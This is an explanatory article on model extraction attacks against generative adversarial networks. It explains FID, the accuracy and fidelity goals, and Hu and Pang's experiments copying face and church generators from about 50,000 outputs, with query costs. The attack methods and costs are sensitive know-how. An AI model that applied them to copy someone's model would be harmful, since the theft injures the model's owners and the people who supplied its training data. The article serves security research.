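# Model extraction attacks on GANs: accuracy extraction and fidelity extraction

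## What a GAN is and how a model can be copied through its outputs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that a developer trains against each other until one of them can make new images resembling a given collection. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design. Training a good GAN takes many images, a lot of computing and skilled people, so owners tend to guard the result. They may let customers request images through an interface, or publish a batch of samples, but keep the network's weights (the numbers set during training) private.

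In model extraction, an attacker collects outputs of the target model and trains a new model on them, producing a copy without access to the target's weights. Researchers first did this to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Hu and Pang (2021), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models*, carried out the first systematic study of the attack on GANs. A copy can be judged against either the target model or the data the target was trained on. For a perfect GAN, the two comparisons would give the same result, but real GANs are imperfect, so the results can differ.

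### The training game

The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z, called the latent code, into an image G(z). In the generators that Hu and Pang attacked, the code has 256 or 512 numbers, each drawn from a bell curve. A new code gives a new image, and similar codes usually give similar images. The discriminator, D, takes an image and estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that it came from the training data rather than the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a gang of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

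Write p_r for the distribution of the training images (which kinds of image occur, and how often) and p_g for the distribution of the generator's outputs. Training the discriminator means lowering this loss:

L_D = −E[log D(x)] − E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E denotes an average, over training images x in the first term and over random latent codes z in the second. Hu and Pang mistakenly print the second term as 1 − log D(G(z)). That version of the loss has no lower bound, because a discriminator could keep lowering it by pushing its scores for generated images towards zero.

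If the discriminator gives a real photograph 0.9 and a generated image 0.2, its loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.8, or about 0.33. The loss rises to about 1.39 if the discriminator cannot tell the two apart and outputs 0.5 for both.

In the pure form of the game, training the generator means lowering log(1 − D(G(z))), so that one network's gain is exactly the other's loss. This works badly at the start. Early images are crude, the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the quantity barely moves when the images get a little better. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended a different loss for the generator:

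L_G = −E[log D(G(z))]

This loss keeps the game's end point the same, and it is about a hundred times steeper when the discriminator's score is 0.01. Many later GANs, including the ones that Hu and Pang attacked, replace the logarithms with other functions but keep the same contest between generator and discriminator.

Training alternates between the two networks. The computer draws a batch of training images and a batch of generated ones and adjusts the discriminator to separate them better. Then it draws new latent codes and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator scores the resulting images higher. The generator never receives a training image and learns about p_r only through the discriminator, which is one reason an attacker would want the discriminator too.

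Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this game has a single best outcome for the generator, p_g = p_r, where it reproduces the training distribution exactly. The discriminator then cannot distinguish real images from generated ones, so it outputs 1/2 for every image. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step.

Neither assumption holds in practice. A real generator can express only a limited family of distributions, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that real networks lack the guarantee. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) points out that the usual training method may fail to converge, and that when it does converge, it finds only a local equilibrium, where neither network can improve by changing itself slightly. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, training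 converges to such a point if the two networks learn at suitably different speeds, but this local equilibrium need not be the ideal one. A common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator turns many different latent codes into a few near-identical images and loses most of the variety of the training data. A real GAN therefore ends up with p_g close to p_r but not equal to it.

### Measuring the gap: the Fréchet Inception Distance

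We can't observe the distributions p_r and p_g directly, so we compare a set of images from each. Comparing the images pixel by pixel is of little use, because a good generated face doesn't match any particular photograph. The standard measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced, compares the two sets as wholes.

The calculation passes every image through Inception-v3, an image classifier that its developers had already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, and records the 2,048 numbers that come out of its last pooling layer, close to the end of the network. These numbers respond to visual features more than to individual pixels. Each pile then gets a summary in two parts: the mean μ of its feature vectors, and their covariance Σ, a table of how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The FID between piles a and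 b is

FID = ‖μ_a − μ_b‖² + Tr(Σ_a + Σ_b − 2(Σ_a Σ_b)^(1/2))

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower means closer. If there were only one feature, with mean m and standard deviation s, the formula would shrink to

FID = (m_a − m_b)² + (s_a − s_b)²

Suppose the training images have mean 10 and standard deviation 3 on this feature, and a generator's images have mean 12 and standard deviation 2. The FID is 2² + 1² = 5. A collapsed generator that returned the same average image every time would have mean 10 and standard deviation 0, giving an FID of 0² + 3² = 9. It scores worse even though its mean is exactly right, because the formula also penalizes missing variety.

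*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains that, in one dimension, the distance used to compute the FID between two bell curves is the straight-line distance between two points, with the mean on one axis and the standard deviation on the other. The FID is the square of that distance, so FIDs do not add up. For example, two steps in the same direction, each with an FID of 1, give an FID of 4 between the end points.

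Heusel and colleagues tested the FID by damaging photographs of faces. They added noise, blurred the pictures, covered parts with black rectangles, swirled them, and mixed in photographs of unrelated things. For each kind of damage, the FID rose as the damage increased. An early GAN they trained on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, reached an FID of 21.4 with ordinary training and 12.5 with their two learning speeds. They used 50,000 generated images for each measurement, and Hu and Pang later did the same.

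FID uses only means and covariances, so distributions with quite different shapes can have an FID of zero. In the example above, a generator whose images scored 7 half the time and 13 the other half would match the training data's mean and standard deviation but never produce a typical image. An FID computed from a finite sample is also somewhat above zero even when the two distributions are identical, so a low FID reflects both real difference and sampling error.

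With that caution, the figures suggest that the gap persists in good GANs. The best target generator that Hu and Pang trained had an FID of 3.40 on CelebA. More recently, in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet, a much more varied collection. This was the best result for a model that makes each image in a single step.

### GANs in 2026

*Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) reports that GANs were for several years the leading method for turning one kind of image into another, sharpening low-resolution pictures, and generating faces. Diffusion models then overtook them in quality and variety, and most new image generators are no longer GANs. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many steps. Its training is more stable than that of a GAN, in which two networks compete.

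*Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes GANs as still the method of choice when a user needs an image quickly, in a single pass, or wants to control its details through the latent code, and doesn't need it to follow written instructions closely, which diffusion systems do better. Adversarial training is also used with diffusion models. *ROAD* (2026) uses a GAN loss alone to turn SDXL, a large diffusion model, into a generator that needs only one step. Its FID of 11.03 was the best in the comparison, though most of the other methods combine several losses and training stages.

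### Copying a classifier

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that an attacker can copy a model through a paid interface without initially knowing its parameters or training data. The attacker has black-box access, which means sending inputs and reading outputs.

The simplest case is logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each of an input's d features by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. The services they studied returned this probability along with the predicted category. Anyone can use a logarithm to convert the probability back into the total, so each query gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the constant. So d + 1 random queries are enough to solve for the whole model, which means three queries for a model with two features.

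Tramèr and colleagues tested their attacks on the machine-learning services of Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. Copying one logistic regression on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The target that took the most work, a decision tree on BigML, required 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. Each copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. At Google's minimum price at the time, fifty cents per thousand queries, 4,013 queries would have cost about two dollars.

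The obvious countermeasure, returning the category without the probability, only slowed the attack. Copies still agreed with their targets on more than 99% of possible inputs, but making them took up to a hundred times as many queries. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that attackers may want to avoid paying per query, learn something about private training data, or study a spam or fraud filter before trying to evade it.

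Researchers have since attacked much larger systems. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists extraction attacks on language models, diffusion models and components of self-driving cars, among others.

### Why a generator is different

A classifier answers each query with a label, often with a probability that shows how near the input lay to the boundary between categories. The attacker can train a copy on these pairs of inputs and answers, then check it on a test set where every item has a right answer. Hu and Pang observe that a generator returns only an image, with no label or probability, and that there is no correct image for a given latent code. A copy might turn the same code into a different face from the original's and still be excellent, provided that it produces the same range of faces with the same frequencies.

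The attacker therefore copies a distribution. The basic method is to collect a large number of the target's images and train a new GAN on them. This second GAN has its own discriminator, which learns to separate the target's images from the copy's. Let p_c be the distribution of the copy's outputs. The result of Goodfellow and colleagues applies here too, with the target's outputs as the training data, so the ideal end point is p_c = p_g. Perfect training would reproduce the target model's distribution, including its mistakes, rather than p_r, the distribution of the target's training data. Closeness to the target (fidelity) and closeness to the target's training data (accuracy) are therefore separate goals. FID can measure both, since it works on any two sets of images.

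How far an attacker can get with either depends on what is to hand. Hu and Pang consider four things:

- **Published images.** The owner has released a batch of the generator's output. The attacker pays nothing and sends no queries, but cannot ask for more.
- **The ability to send latent codes.** The attacker queries the generator through an interface and gets one image back for each code, for as long as the budget or the owner's patience lasts.
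- **Part of the training data.** Some of the real images have become available, for instance because the owner released a sample of them.
- **The discriminator.** This is the hardest to come by. Only the generator is needed to make images, and developers usually discard the discriminator once training is over.

Hu and Pang treat published images and images from queries alike because their basic attack uses only the images. Both kinds come from p_g, so collecting more of them only gives a more precise estimate of p_g. Real training images come from p_r, and the discriminator has learned from p_r directly, so an attacker needs these sources to correct the target's mistakes.

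## Two meanings of a good copy: accuracy and fidelity

The two terms come from research on classifiers. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) sorted extraction attacks by what the attacker wants from the copy. An accurate copy gives the right answers, while a faithful copy gives the same answers as the target, including the wrong ones. The two goals conflict only when the target makes mistakes.

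Suppose a target model labels ten photographs as cat or dog, and gets the first eight right and the last two wrong. Here are three possible copies:

- Copy A gives the same ten labels as the target. It has eight right answers and agrees with the target ten times.
- Copy B labels every photograph correctly. It has ten right answers but agrees with the target only eight times.
- Copy C gets the first two wrong and the other eight right. It has eight right answers, like the target, but agrees with it only six times.

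A and C are equally accurate, so they would look like equally good copies to anyone who saw only their test scores. Agreement with the target does, however, limit how far a copy's accuracy can differ from the target's. A copy that agrees with this target on nine photographs out of ten must get either seven or nine right, depending on which label it changed.

In symbols, let T(x) be the target's label for an input x, C(x) the copy's label, and y the correct one. Jagielski and colleagues define the goals like this:

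- **Task accuracy extraction** maximizes the probability that C(x) = y, for inputs drawn from the task itself.
- **Fidelity extraction** maximizes the probability that C(x) = T(x), for inputs drawn from some distribution that matters to the attacker.
- **Functionally equivalent extraction** requires C(x) = T(x) for every possible input, even ones that would never turn up in practice, such as random static.

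Functional equivalence is the highest possible fidelity, and the most an attacker can achieve from outputs alone. Recovering the exact weights is impossible for many networks because different weights can compute the same function. In a common type of network, for example, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the ones coming out leaves every output unchanged. Even functional equivalence is usually too hard to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues achieved it for small two-layer networks, using very precise outputs, but they also proved that some networks would take an exponential number of queries to copy this way.

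### Why an attacker might want the mistakes

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives for extracting a model. A thief wants a working model without paying to develop one, so accuracy matters most, and a copy that outperforms the target is even better. Someone doing reconnaissance wants to attack the target and uses the copy for practice. For example, an attacker can look for images that fool the copy and then try them on the target. This works more often if the two models make the same mistakes. Fidelity also helps an attacker work out whether a particular record was in the target's training data, because the attacker relies on how confident the target is about each answer.

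In Jagielski and colleagues' largest experiment, the target was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs. They trained two networks of the same design on about 1.3 million images, one with the dataset's own labels and the other with the target's answers as labels. When each network's top five guesses were counted, the one trained on the target's answers had higher accuracy (94.26% versus 93.70%) and higher fidelity to the target (96.24% versus 95.11%). The gain in fidelity was about twice the gain in accuracy.

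Randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, limits fidelity however many queries the attacker makes. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies on the same labelled pictures of clothing. With different random choices, the copies gave the same answer on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to fool the target, and 60.2% of images of pure noise. Fixing the random choices raised agreement on ordinary images only to 93.7%, because the graphics hardware also adds some randomness. Since agreement varies so much between types of image, a fidelity score is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it covers.

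The distinction also applies to language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six extraction attacks, each with a budget of 1,000 queries. The attack whose copy best matched the target's wording did not produce the most capable copy. Another attack, Model Leeching, produced a copy with nearly the best task scores but the lowest fidelity of the six.

### The two goals for a GAN

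A GAN has no answer key, so Hu and Pang replaced answers with distributions. Their definitions are:

- **Fidelity extraction** builds a copy that minimizes S(p_c, p_g), the difference between the copy and the target.
- **Accuracy extraction** builds a copy that minimizes S(p_c, p_r), the difference between the copy and the target's training data.

Hu and Pang call S a "similarity function", which is confusing because the attacker wants S to be small. They use FID for S, mainly because it is quick to compute and robust. The fidelity distance is then FID(p_c, p_g) and the accuracy distance is FID(p_c, p_r). Lower values are better for both distances, unlike the percentages for classifiers, so a copy with high fidelity has a low fidelity distance.

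Copying a distribution rather than answers also makes accuracy harder to achieve than fidelity. For classifiers, Jagielski and colleagues consider accuracy the easiest of their goals, because the copy needn't reproduce the target's mistakes. Their attacker already has real photographs and only needs labels for them. With a GAN, the attacker gets the whole image from the target, so collecting more outputs doesn't remove the target's flaws.

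The attacker can estimate the fidelity distance by comparing the copy's images with the target's, but estimating the accuracy distance requires the target's training data, which the attacker usually doesn't have. Hu and Pang therefore reported results from the stage of a copy's training with the lowest fidelity distance, and gave the accuracy distance at that same stage.

They also see different harms in the two goals. A faithful copy gives the attacker a generator to use or adapt to other images. An accurate copy comes closer to the private or commercially valuable data used to train the target, so it threatens the people and companies who supplied that data as well as the model's owner.

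### A swap of names between two versions

The definitions above come from Hu and Pang's conference paper of December 2021. Their January 2021 preprint of the same research, *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, uses the two terms the other way round, so readers who look up this work can easily mix them up.

The preprint and the conference paper use "accuracy" and "fidelity" in opposite ways. In the preprint, accuracy means how closely the copy matches the target, and fidelity means closeness to the training data. The conference paper uses "fidelity" for the comparison between the two models and "accuracy" for closeness to the training data.

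The later names fit the classifier definitions better. A copy that matches p_g reproduces the target's errors, which is what fidelity means for a classifier. Matching p_r is closer to accuracy, because it brings the copy nearer to what the target was supposed to learn. The preprint uses "fidelity" inconsistently, since its background section explains the term for classifiers as replicating the target's errors, but its next section uses it to mean closeness to the training data.

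The swap can change the meaning of a result. The preprint concludes that certain defences degrade the "fidelity" of copies, meaning that they move copies further from the training data. The conference paper uses "accuracy" in the same conclusion. A reader who applies the later definitions to the preprint would think that the defences move copies further from the target.

### The same fidelity distance, different accuracy distances

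A case with a single feature shows how far the two goals can separate. Let the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and let the target have learned the right spread but the wrong mean, so that its outputs follow N(1,1). The target's own FID is then 1² + 0² = 1. Five possible copies compare as follows:

| Copy's mean | Copy's standard deviation | Fidelity distance | Accuracy distance |
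|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the target) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 (same as the training data) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three middle copies have the same fidelity distance, but their accuracy distances differ by a factor of up to nine. The copy with mean 0.5 is closer to the real data than the target is, because its error in copying the target happens to cancel half of the target's own error. A perfectly faithful copy can't be closer to the real data than the target is, since it has the same error. The perfectly accurate copy has the largest fidelity distance in the table.

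With mean and standard deviation as coordinates, the training data is at (0, 1) and the target is at (1, 1). All copies with a fidelity distance of 0.25 lie on a circle of radius 0.5 around the target. The nearest point on the circle is 0.5 from the training data and the farthest is 1.5, and squaring these distances gives the 0.25 and 2.25 in the table. An attacker who sees only the target's outputs knows the centre of the circle but not the direction from there to the training data.

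### How much fidelity reveals about accuracy

The same reasoning works for real images with their 2,048 features. The square root of the FID is the 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians (bell curves) fitted to the two sets of image features. This is roughly the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It obeys the triangle inequality, so going from A to B through C is never shorter than going directly.

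The triangle inequality holds for the means by ordinary geometry. For the covariances, *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices* (Bhatia, Jain and Lim, 2017) gives a short argument. A covariance matrix A has many square roots, meaning matrices M for which M times its own transpose gives A, and they differ only by a rotation. The distance between A and B is the smallest straight-line distance between any root of A and any root of B. If we fix one root of a third matrix C, we can choose the root of A and the root of B nearest to it. By the ordinary triangle inequality, these two roots are no farther apart than the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. The distance between A and B is no larger than the distance between these two roots, because it is the minimum over all roots.

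Write f for the fidelity distance, t for the target's own FID and a for the accuracy distance. The copy, the target and the training data form a triangle with sides √f, √t and √a, so

(√t − √f)² ≤ a ≤ (√t + √f)²

Hu and Pang's best target on celebrity faces had an FID of 3.40, and their most faithful copy of it had a fidelity distance of 1.02. The square roots are about 1.84 and 1.01. They differ by 0.83 and add up to 2.85, so the copy's accuracy distance had to be between the squares of those two numbers, about 0.7 and 8.1. Hu and Pang measured 4.93.

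That range is wide even though the fidelity distance is good, because it depends on the square root of the fidelity distance, which shrinks more slowly than the distance itself. The copy could be much better than the target or more than twice as bad. To guarantee an accuracy distance within 10% of the target's 3.40, the fidelity distance would have to be about 0.008, less than a hundredth of what Hu and Pang achieved.

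The ends of the range are also unlikely. A copy reaches the lower end only if it deviates from the target directly towards the training data. With thousands of features, it could deviate in a great many directions, and an error unrelated to the target's own would usually lie nearly at right angles to it. If the geometry were flat, as on the plane above, Pythagoras's theorem would then give an accuracy distance of 3.40 + 1.02 = 4.42. The measured 4.93 is a bit higher, which suggests that the copy drifted slightly away from the real data. An attacker who uses only the target's images should expect somewhat worse accuracy than the target's, although the inequality allows for better.

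*A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (Fang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) applies the triangle inequality to square roots of FID in a related problem. Many image generators first produce a compressed code, which a separate network, the decoder, turns into a picture. Developers often judge a decoder by how well it rebuilds real images from their codes. The paper shows that, when distances are measured as square roots of FID, the error on newly generated images is at most the rebuilding error plus a term for the mismatch between real and generated codes. When that mismatch is large, the rebuilding error is a poor predictor of the error on new images. Among the 13 systems compared, the one with the worst FID on new images (62.92) was among the best at rebuilding images (0.16), and the one with the best FID on new images (8.38) was among the worst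 at rebuilding them. Similarly, a copy of a GAN can have a good fidelity distance but poor accuracy when the target GAN's output is far from its training data.

The inequality doesn't require the image features to be normally distributed, because it concerns only their means and covariances. It holds exactly for measured FIDs if the same batch of target images is used to compute both f and t. Otherwise there is sampling error, which can matter even with large samples. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites an artificial example with 2,048 features in which FIDs computed from 50,000 samples consistently put two distributions in the wrong order. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, adds that resizing or compressing the images differently can change the score, and in extreme cases a degraded image set gets a better FID. Small differences between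 two copies' distances are therefore weak evidence that one copy is better, particularly if different teams measured them.

### What a comparison of distributions leaves out

Even a perfect measurement of the difference between p_c and p_g would not show whether the copy and the target produce the same image from the same latent code. For example, the target generator could be G(z) = z + 1 and the copy G′(z) = 1 − z, where z follows N(0,1). Because N(0,1) is symmetric around zero, −z has the same distribution as z, so both generators' outputs follow N(1,1) and the fidelity distance is zero. But the two outputs are equal only when z = 0. At z = 1, the target outputs 2 and the copy outputs 0.

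The average squared difference between the two generators' outputs for the same code is 4. For two independent draws from N(1,1), the average squared difference is only 2. So a random draw from the target's own outputs would predict the target's response to a given code better than this "perfect" copy does.

The equivalent check for a classifier would compare only how often the target and the copy label a photograph "cat", not whether they give that label to the same photographs. This would not count as fidelity for a classifier, but it is often reasonable for a GAN, since many users only want new faces. The basic attack also ignores the codes, so it does not train the copy to produce the same image as the target from the same code.

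The codes matter to someone who wants to control the output. Suppose the owner of a face generator finds that a certain change to the code adds glasses. The same change could do something different in a copy, even one with a fidelity distance of zero, and the attacker would have to search for the right change. Functional equivalence, in the sense of Jagielski and colleagues, would require G′(z) = G(z) for every code z, which is a stricter condition than a fidelity distance of zero.

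### When the input is an image

An image-translation GAN might turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. The input is meaningful to the user, who expects the same horse back with stripes, in the same pose and field. A copy that returned excellent zebras unrelated to the submitted photographs would be useless, so fidelity for this kind of GAN has to hold for each input.

*Towards Model Extraction Attacks in GAN-Based Image Translation via Domain Shift Mitigation* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines two goals for this setting. Let T(x) be the target's translation of an input image x, C(x) the copy's translation, Y the domain the translations should belong to (zebra photographs, for example), d a measure of distance, and E an average over test images.

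- **Functionality extraction** aims for a small value of E[d(C(x), Y)]. The copy should do the job, whether or not it does it in the target's way.
- **Fidelity extraction** aims for a small value of E[d(C(x), T(x))]. The copy should turn each input into the image that the target would have made from it.

Functionality corresponds to accuracy here, and Mi and colleagues note that a copy may even outperform its target by this measure. They add that functionality and fidelity can vary independently. When they copied a GAN that turns photographs into Van Gogh paintings, the copy's FID from the painting domain was 110.00, almost the same as the target's 109.78, yet the FID between the copy's outputs and the target's was 59.09.

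Functionality doesn't have a single right answer for each input, since many different zebra pictures would do for one horse. Y is a whole collection of images, so it is natural to measure the distance to it by comparing sets. Mi and colleagues do this with FID and a related measure, the Kernel Inception Distance. For changes of style, however, they also use these two measures for fidelity, although their fidelity formula compares the two translations of each input. Shuffling the copy's outputs among the inputs would leave both scores unchanged, so we can't use them to check that each horse became the right zebra.

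Their test on super-resolution, which turns a small image into a larger, sharper one, does follow the formula. For each input, they compare the two outputs pixel by pixel and with a measure of how similar two images look to people, then average each result over the test images.

Mi and colleagues also attacked commercial services. They could not compare their copies with the target models' training data, which they had no access to, so they could report only fidelity.

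## Copying face and church generators from 50,000 images

Hu and Pang trained their target models themselves, so they had the training data and could measure both fidelity distance and accuracy distance for every copy.

### The targets and the attack

Hu and Pang attacked two GAN designs, PGGAN (Progressive GAN) and SNGAN (Spectral Normalization GAN). *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) introduced PGGAN, which starts training with images of 4 by 4 pixels and then repeatedly adds layers that double the resolution. The network therefore learns the overall layout of a picture before the details. SNGAN rescales the weights in each layer to keep training stable.

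They trained PGGAN and SNGAN separately on the 202,599 celebrity photographs in CelebA and on 126,277 photographs of churches from LSUN, a large set of pictures of scenes and objects. They first shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels. On faces, PGGAN reached an FID of 3.40 and SNGAN 7.60. Both did worse on churches, with FIDs of 5.88 and 12.72.

The attacker in this experiment has black-box access to the target, but no real images and no knowledge of the target's design. They collect 50,000 images generated by the target, train a new GAN on them using the settings recommended for that GAN, and keep the version with the lowest fidelity distance. Hu and Pang copied each of the four targets with both designs, making eight copies.

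| Images | Target (its own FID) | Copy | Fidelity distance | Accuracy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | PGGAN (3.40) | PGGAN | 1.02 | 4.93 |
| Faces | PGGAN (3.40) | SNGAN | 4.49 | 9.29 |
| Faces | SNGAN (7.60) | PGGAN | 1.39 | 9.57 |
| Faces | SNGAN (7.60) | SNGAN | 5.34 | 17.32 |
| Churches | PGGAN (5.88) | PGGAN | 1.68 | 8.28 |
| Churches | PGGAN (5.88) | SNGAN | 6.11 | 14.05 |
| Churches | SNGAN (12.72) | PGGAN | 2.21 | 14.56 |
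| Churches | SNGAN (12.72) | SNGAN | 8.76 | 30.04 |

The PGGAN that copied the PGGAN face generator gave the best result. Its fidelity distance was less than a third of the target's FID against real faces, and its accuracy distance was about 45% larger than that FID. The worst result came from the SNGAN that copied the SNGAN church generator. It had a fidelity distance of 8.76 and an accuracy distance of 30.04, more than twice the target's FID of 12.72. All eight copies were farther from the training data than their targets.

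Even so, some of the copies would save an attacker a lot of work. The SNGAN copy of the PGGAN church generator, made without any real photographs of churches, had an accuracy distance of 14.05. That is close to the 12.72 reached by an SNGAN trained on all 126,277 real photographs. Hu and Pang did not test an SNGAN trained on only 50,000 real photographs, which would have been a useful comparison.

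Generated images also seem easier to learn than real ones. Both designs got closer to the generated images they were copying than to real photographs of the same subject, although they had far fewer images to learn from. PGGAN, for example, got within 5.88 of the real churches, but within 1.68 and 2.21 of the two generators' churches. According to Hu and Pang, this is because a target generator is much simpler to approximate than the real world.

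### Why a stronger network makes a better copy

Using PGGAN instead of SNGAN to copy the SNGAN church generator cut the fidelity distance from 8.76 to 2.21 and roughly halved the accuracy distance. The results for faces were similar. Hu and Pang attribute the improvement to PGGAN being the stronger model, and conclude that attackers benefit from using a copying network larger than the target.

Size is probably not the whole explanation. An SNGAN can in principle reproduce another SNGAN exactly, because it could have the same weights. So when SNGAN copied SNGAN, the difficulty was finding good weights, which PGGAN's training method may do better. In a test on CelebA faces at 128 by 128 pixels, *Progressive Growing of GANs* found that growing the network in stages gave a considerably better final result in about half the training time. Hu and Pang's two designs also differ in their loss functions,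 normalization and latent code length, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effects of these other differences.

A strong copying network can't compensate for a weak target generator. PGGAN had an accuracy distance of 3.40 when it learned from real faces, but 9.57 when it copied the SNGAN face generator, because it also learned SNGAN's mistakes.

The table also gives some evidence of whether a copy adds new errors or repeats the target's. If a copy's errors were unrelated to the target's, its accuracy distance would be roughly the target's FID plus the fidelity distance, by the Pythagorean argument in the previous section. For the four PGGAN copies, the measured accuracy distance is within 12% of that sum. For the SNGAN copies of SNGAN targets, it is 34% larger than the sum on faces and 40% larger on churches. This suggests that an SNGAN copying another SNGAN tends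 to err in the same direction as its target, so their errors reinforce each other.

A later experiment gives some support to this reading. Hu (2023), in *Privacy Attacks and Protection in Generative Models*, trained a target SNGAN on 20,000 photographs from FFHQ, another collection of faces. Hu then used 50,000 images generated by this target to train copies with SNGAN, PGGAN and StyleGAN, a more recent design. The target's FID was 20.25.

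| Copy | Fidelity distance | Accuracy distance | Target's FID plus fidelity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGAN | 3.13 | 27.60 | 23.38 |
| PGGAN | 2.56 | 23.11 | 22.81 |
| StyleGAN | 2.97 | 21.07 | 23.22 |

Again, only the SNGAN copy was much farther from the real faces than the sum predicts. The StyleGAN copy was slightly closer than predicted, so its errors may have cancelled a little of the target's. The PGGAN copy had the best fidelity distance and the StyleGAN copy had the best accuracy distance, so an attacker who chose between them by fidelity alone would have picked the less accurate one.

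### More images, and what they cost

Hu and Pang repeated the attack on the PGGAN face generator using 10,000 to 90,000 images. Both distances fell as the number of images rose. With 10,000 images, the SNGAN copy did badly, scoring over 10 on both distances.

Accuracy improved only slightly beyond 50,000 images. The PGGAN copy's accuracy distance fell from 4.93 at 50,000 images to 4.44 at 90,000, while the target's own FID was 3.40. Using 80% more images closed about a third of the gap between the copy's distance and the target's FID. More of the same images should eventually bring the copy's accuracy distance close to 3.40, but probably not much lower.

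To estimate the cost, Hu and Pang used the price of Google's Cloud Vision service, which analyses images rather than generating them. Google charged $1.50 per thousand requests and made the first thousand each month free. At that price, 10,000 queries cost $13.50 and 90,000 cost $133.50. The 50,000 queries used to make each copy in the first table would cost $73.50.

The estimate leaves out the computing needed to train the copy. As a rough upper end, *Progressive Growing of GANs* reports that training PGGAN on faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels took four days on eight data-centre graphics processors. Images of 64 by 64 pixels have 1/256 as many pixels and need much less computing. The queries are so cheap that price alone would not deter many attackers. Hu and Pang consider limiting the number of images relatively safe.

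### Guessing the latent codes

An attacker who sends latent codes to the target may not know which distribution was used to train it. Hu and Pang tested this case on a PGGAN trained with codes whose values came from a standard normal distribution. They queried it with values drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, then trained copies on the 50,000 images it generated.

The wrong guess did no harm. The PGGAN copy's fidelity distance fell from 1.02 to 0.98 and its accuracy distance from 4.93 to 4.85. The SNGAN copy's fidelity distance fell from 4.49 to 4.29 and its accuracy distance from 9.29 to 9.16. These improvements are too small to mean much without repeated runs.

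PGGAN's design may explain this. Its codes are points on a sphere in 512 dimensions, so only a code's direction matters. If the generator rescales incoming codes to fit that sphere, it removes the most obvious difference between the two kinds of code, which is their length. The evenly spread codes are typically about 13 units long and the bell-curve ones about 23. The individual numbers in the codes still differ, but this difference largely averages out when the first layer adds up 512 of them. A generator that doesn't rescale its codes could be more sensitive to a wrong guess, but Hu and Pang tested only PGGAN here.

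### Common features grow and rare ones shrink

FID is a single number, so it doesn't show what a copy gets wrong. To find out, Hu and Pang ran the training photographs through Inception-v3, the classifier that FID uses, and used k-means, a standard algorithm, to divide the resulting features into 30 clusters of similar images. They then compared the share of images in each cluster for the training data, the target and the copies, using 50,000 images from each generator.

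The target produced too many images from the large clusters of training images and too few from the small ones, and the copies exaggerated both errors.

To summarize the differences, Hu and Pang used the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence. For two lists of shares P and Q, with M the average of the two, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P_i log(P_i / M_i) + ½ Σ Q_i log(Q_i / M_i)

The JS divergence is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose 10% of the training photographs show people in hats, compared with 7% of the target's images and 4% of the copy's. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.0015 between the training data and the target, 0.0022 between the target and the copy, and 0.0071 between the training data and the copy. The last value is almost twice the sum of the other two because the JS divergence, like FID, behaves as a squared distance.

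Hu and Pang's results for the face generators, in thousandths, were:

| Target | Copy | Target to training data | Copy to target | Copy to training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | PGGAN | 4.14 | 1.83 | 9.10 |
| PGGAN | SNGAN | 4.14 | 5.88 | 15.95 |
| SNGAN | PGGAN | 16.36 | 1.60 | 18.56 |
| SNGAN | SNGAN | 16.36 | 8.90 | 34.12 |

In the first row, the copy would be about 6.0 from the training data if its errors were unrelated to the target's, and about 11.5 away if they were in exactly the same direction. The measured distance of 9.10 is closer to 11.5, so this copy mostly continued the target's drift towards common features. The exception is the PGGAN copy of the SNGAN target. Its measured distance of 18.56 is close to the 18.0 expected from unrelated errors, so it inherited a large imbalance from its target but added little to it.

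Chance variation between samples of 50,000 images would produce a divergence of only about 0.2 thousandths, while the smallest divergence between a copy and its target is 1.60. Most of the loss must therefore come from the way the networks learn.

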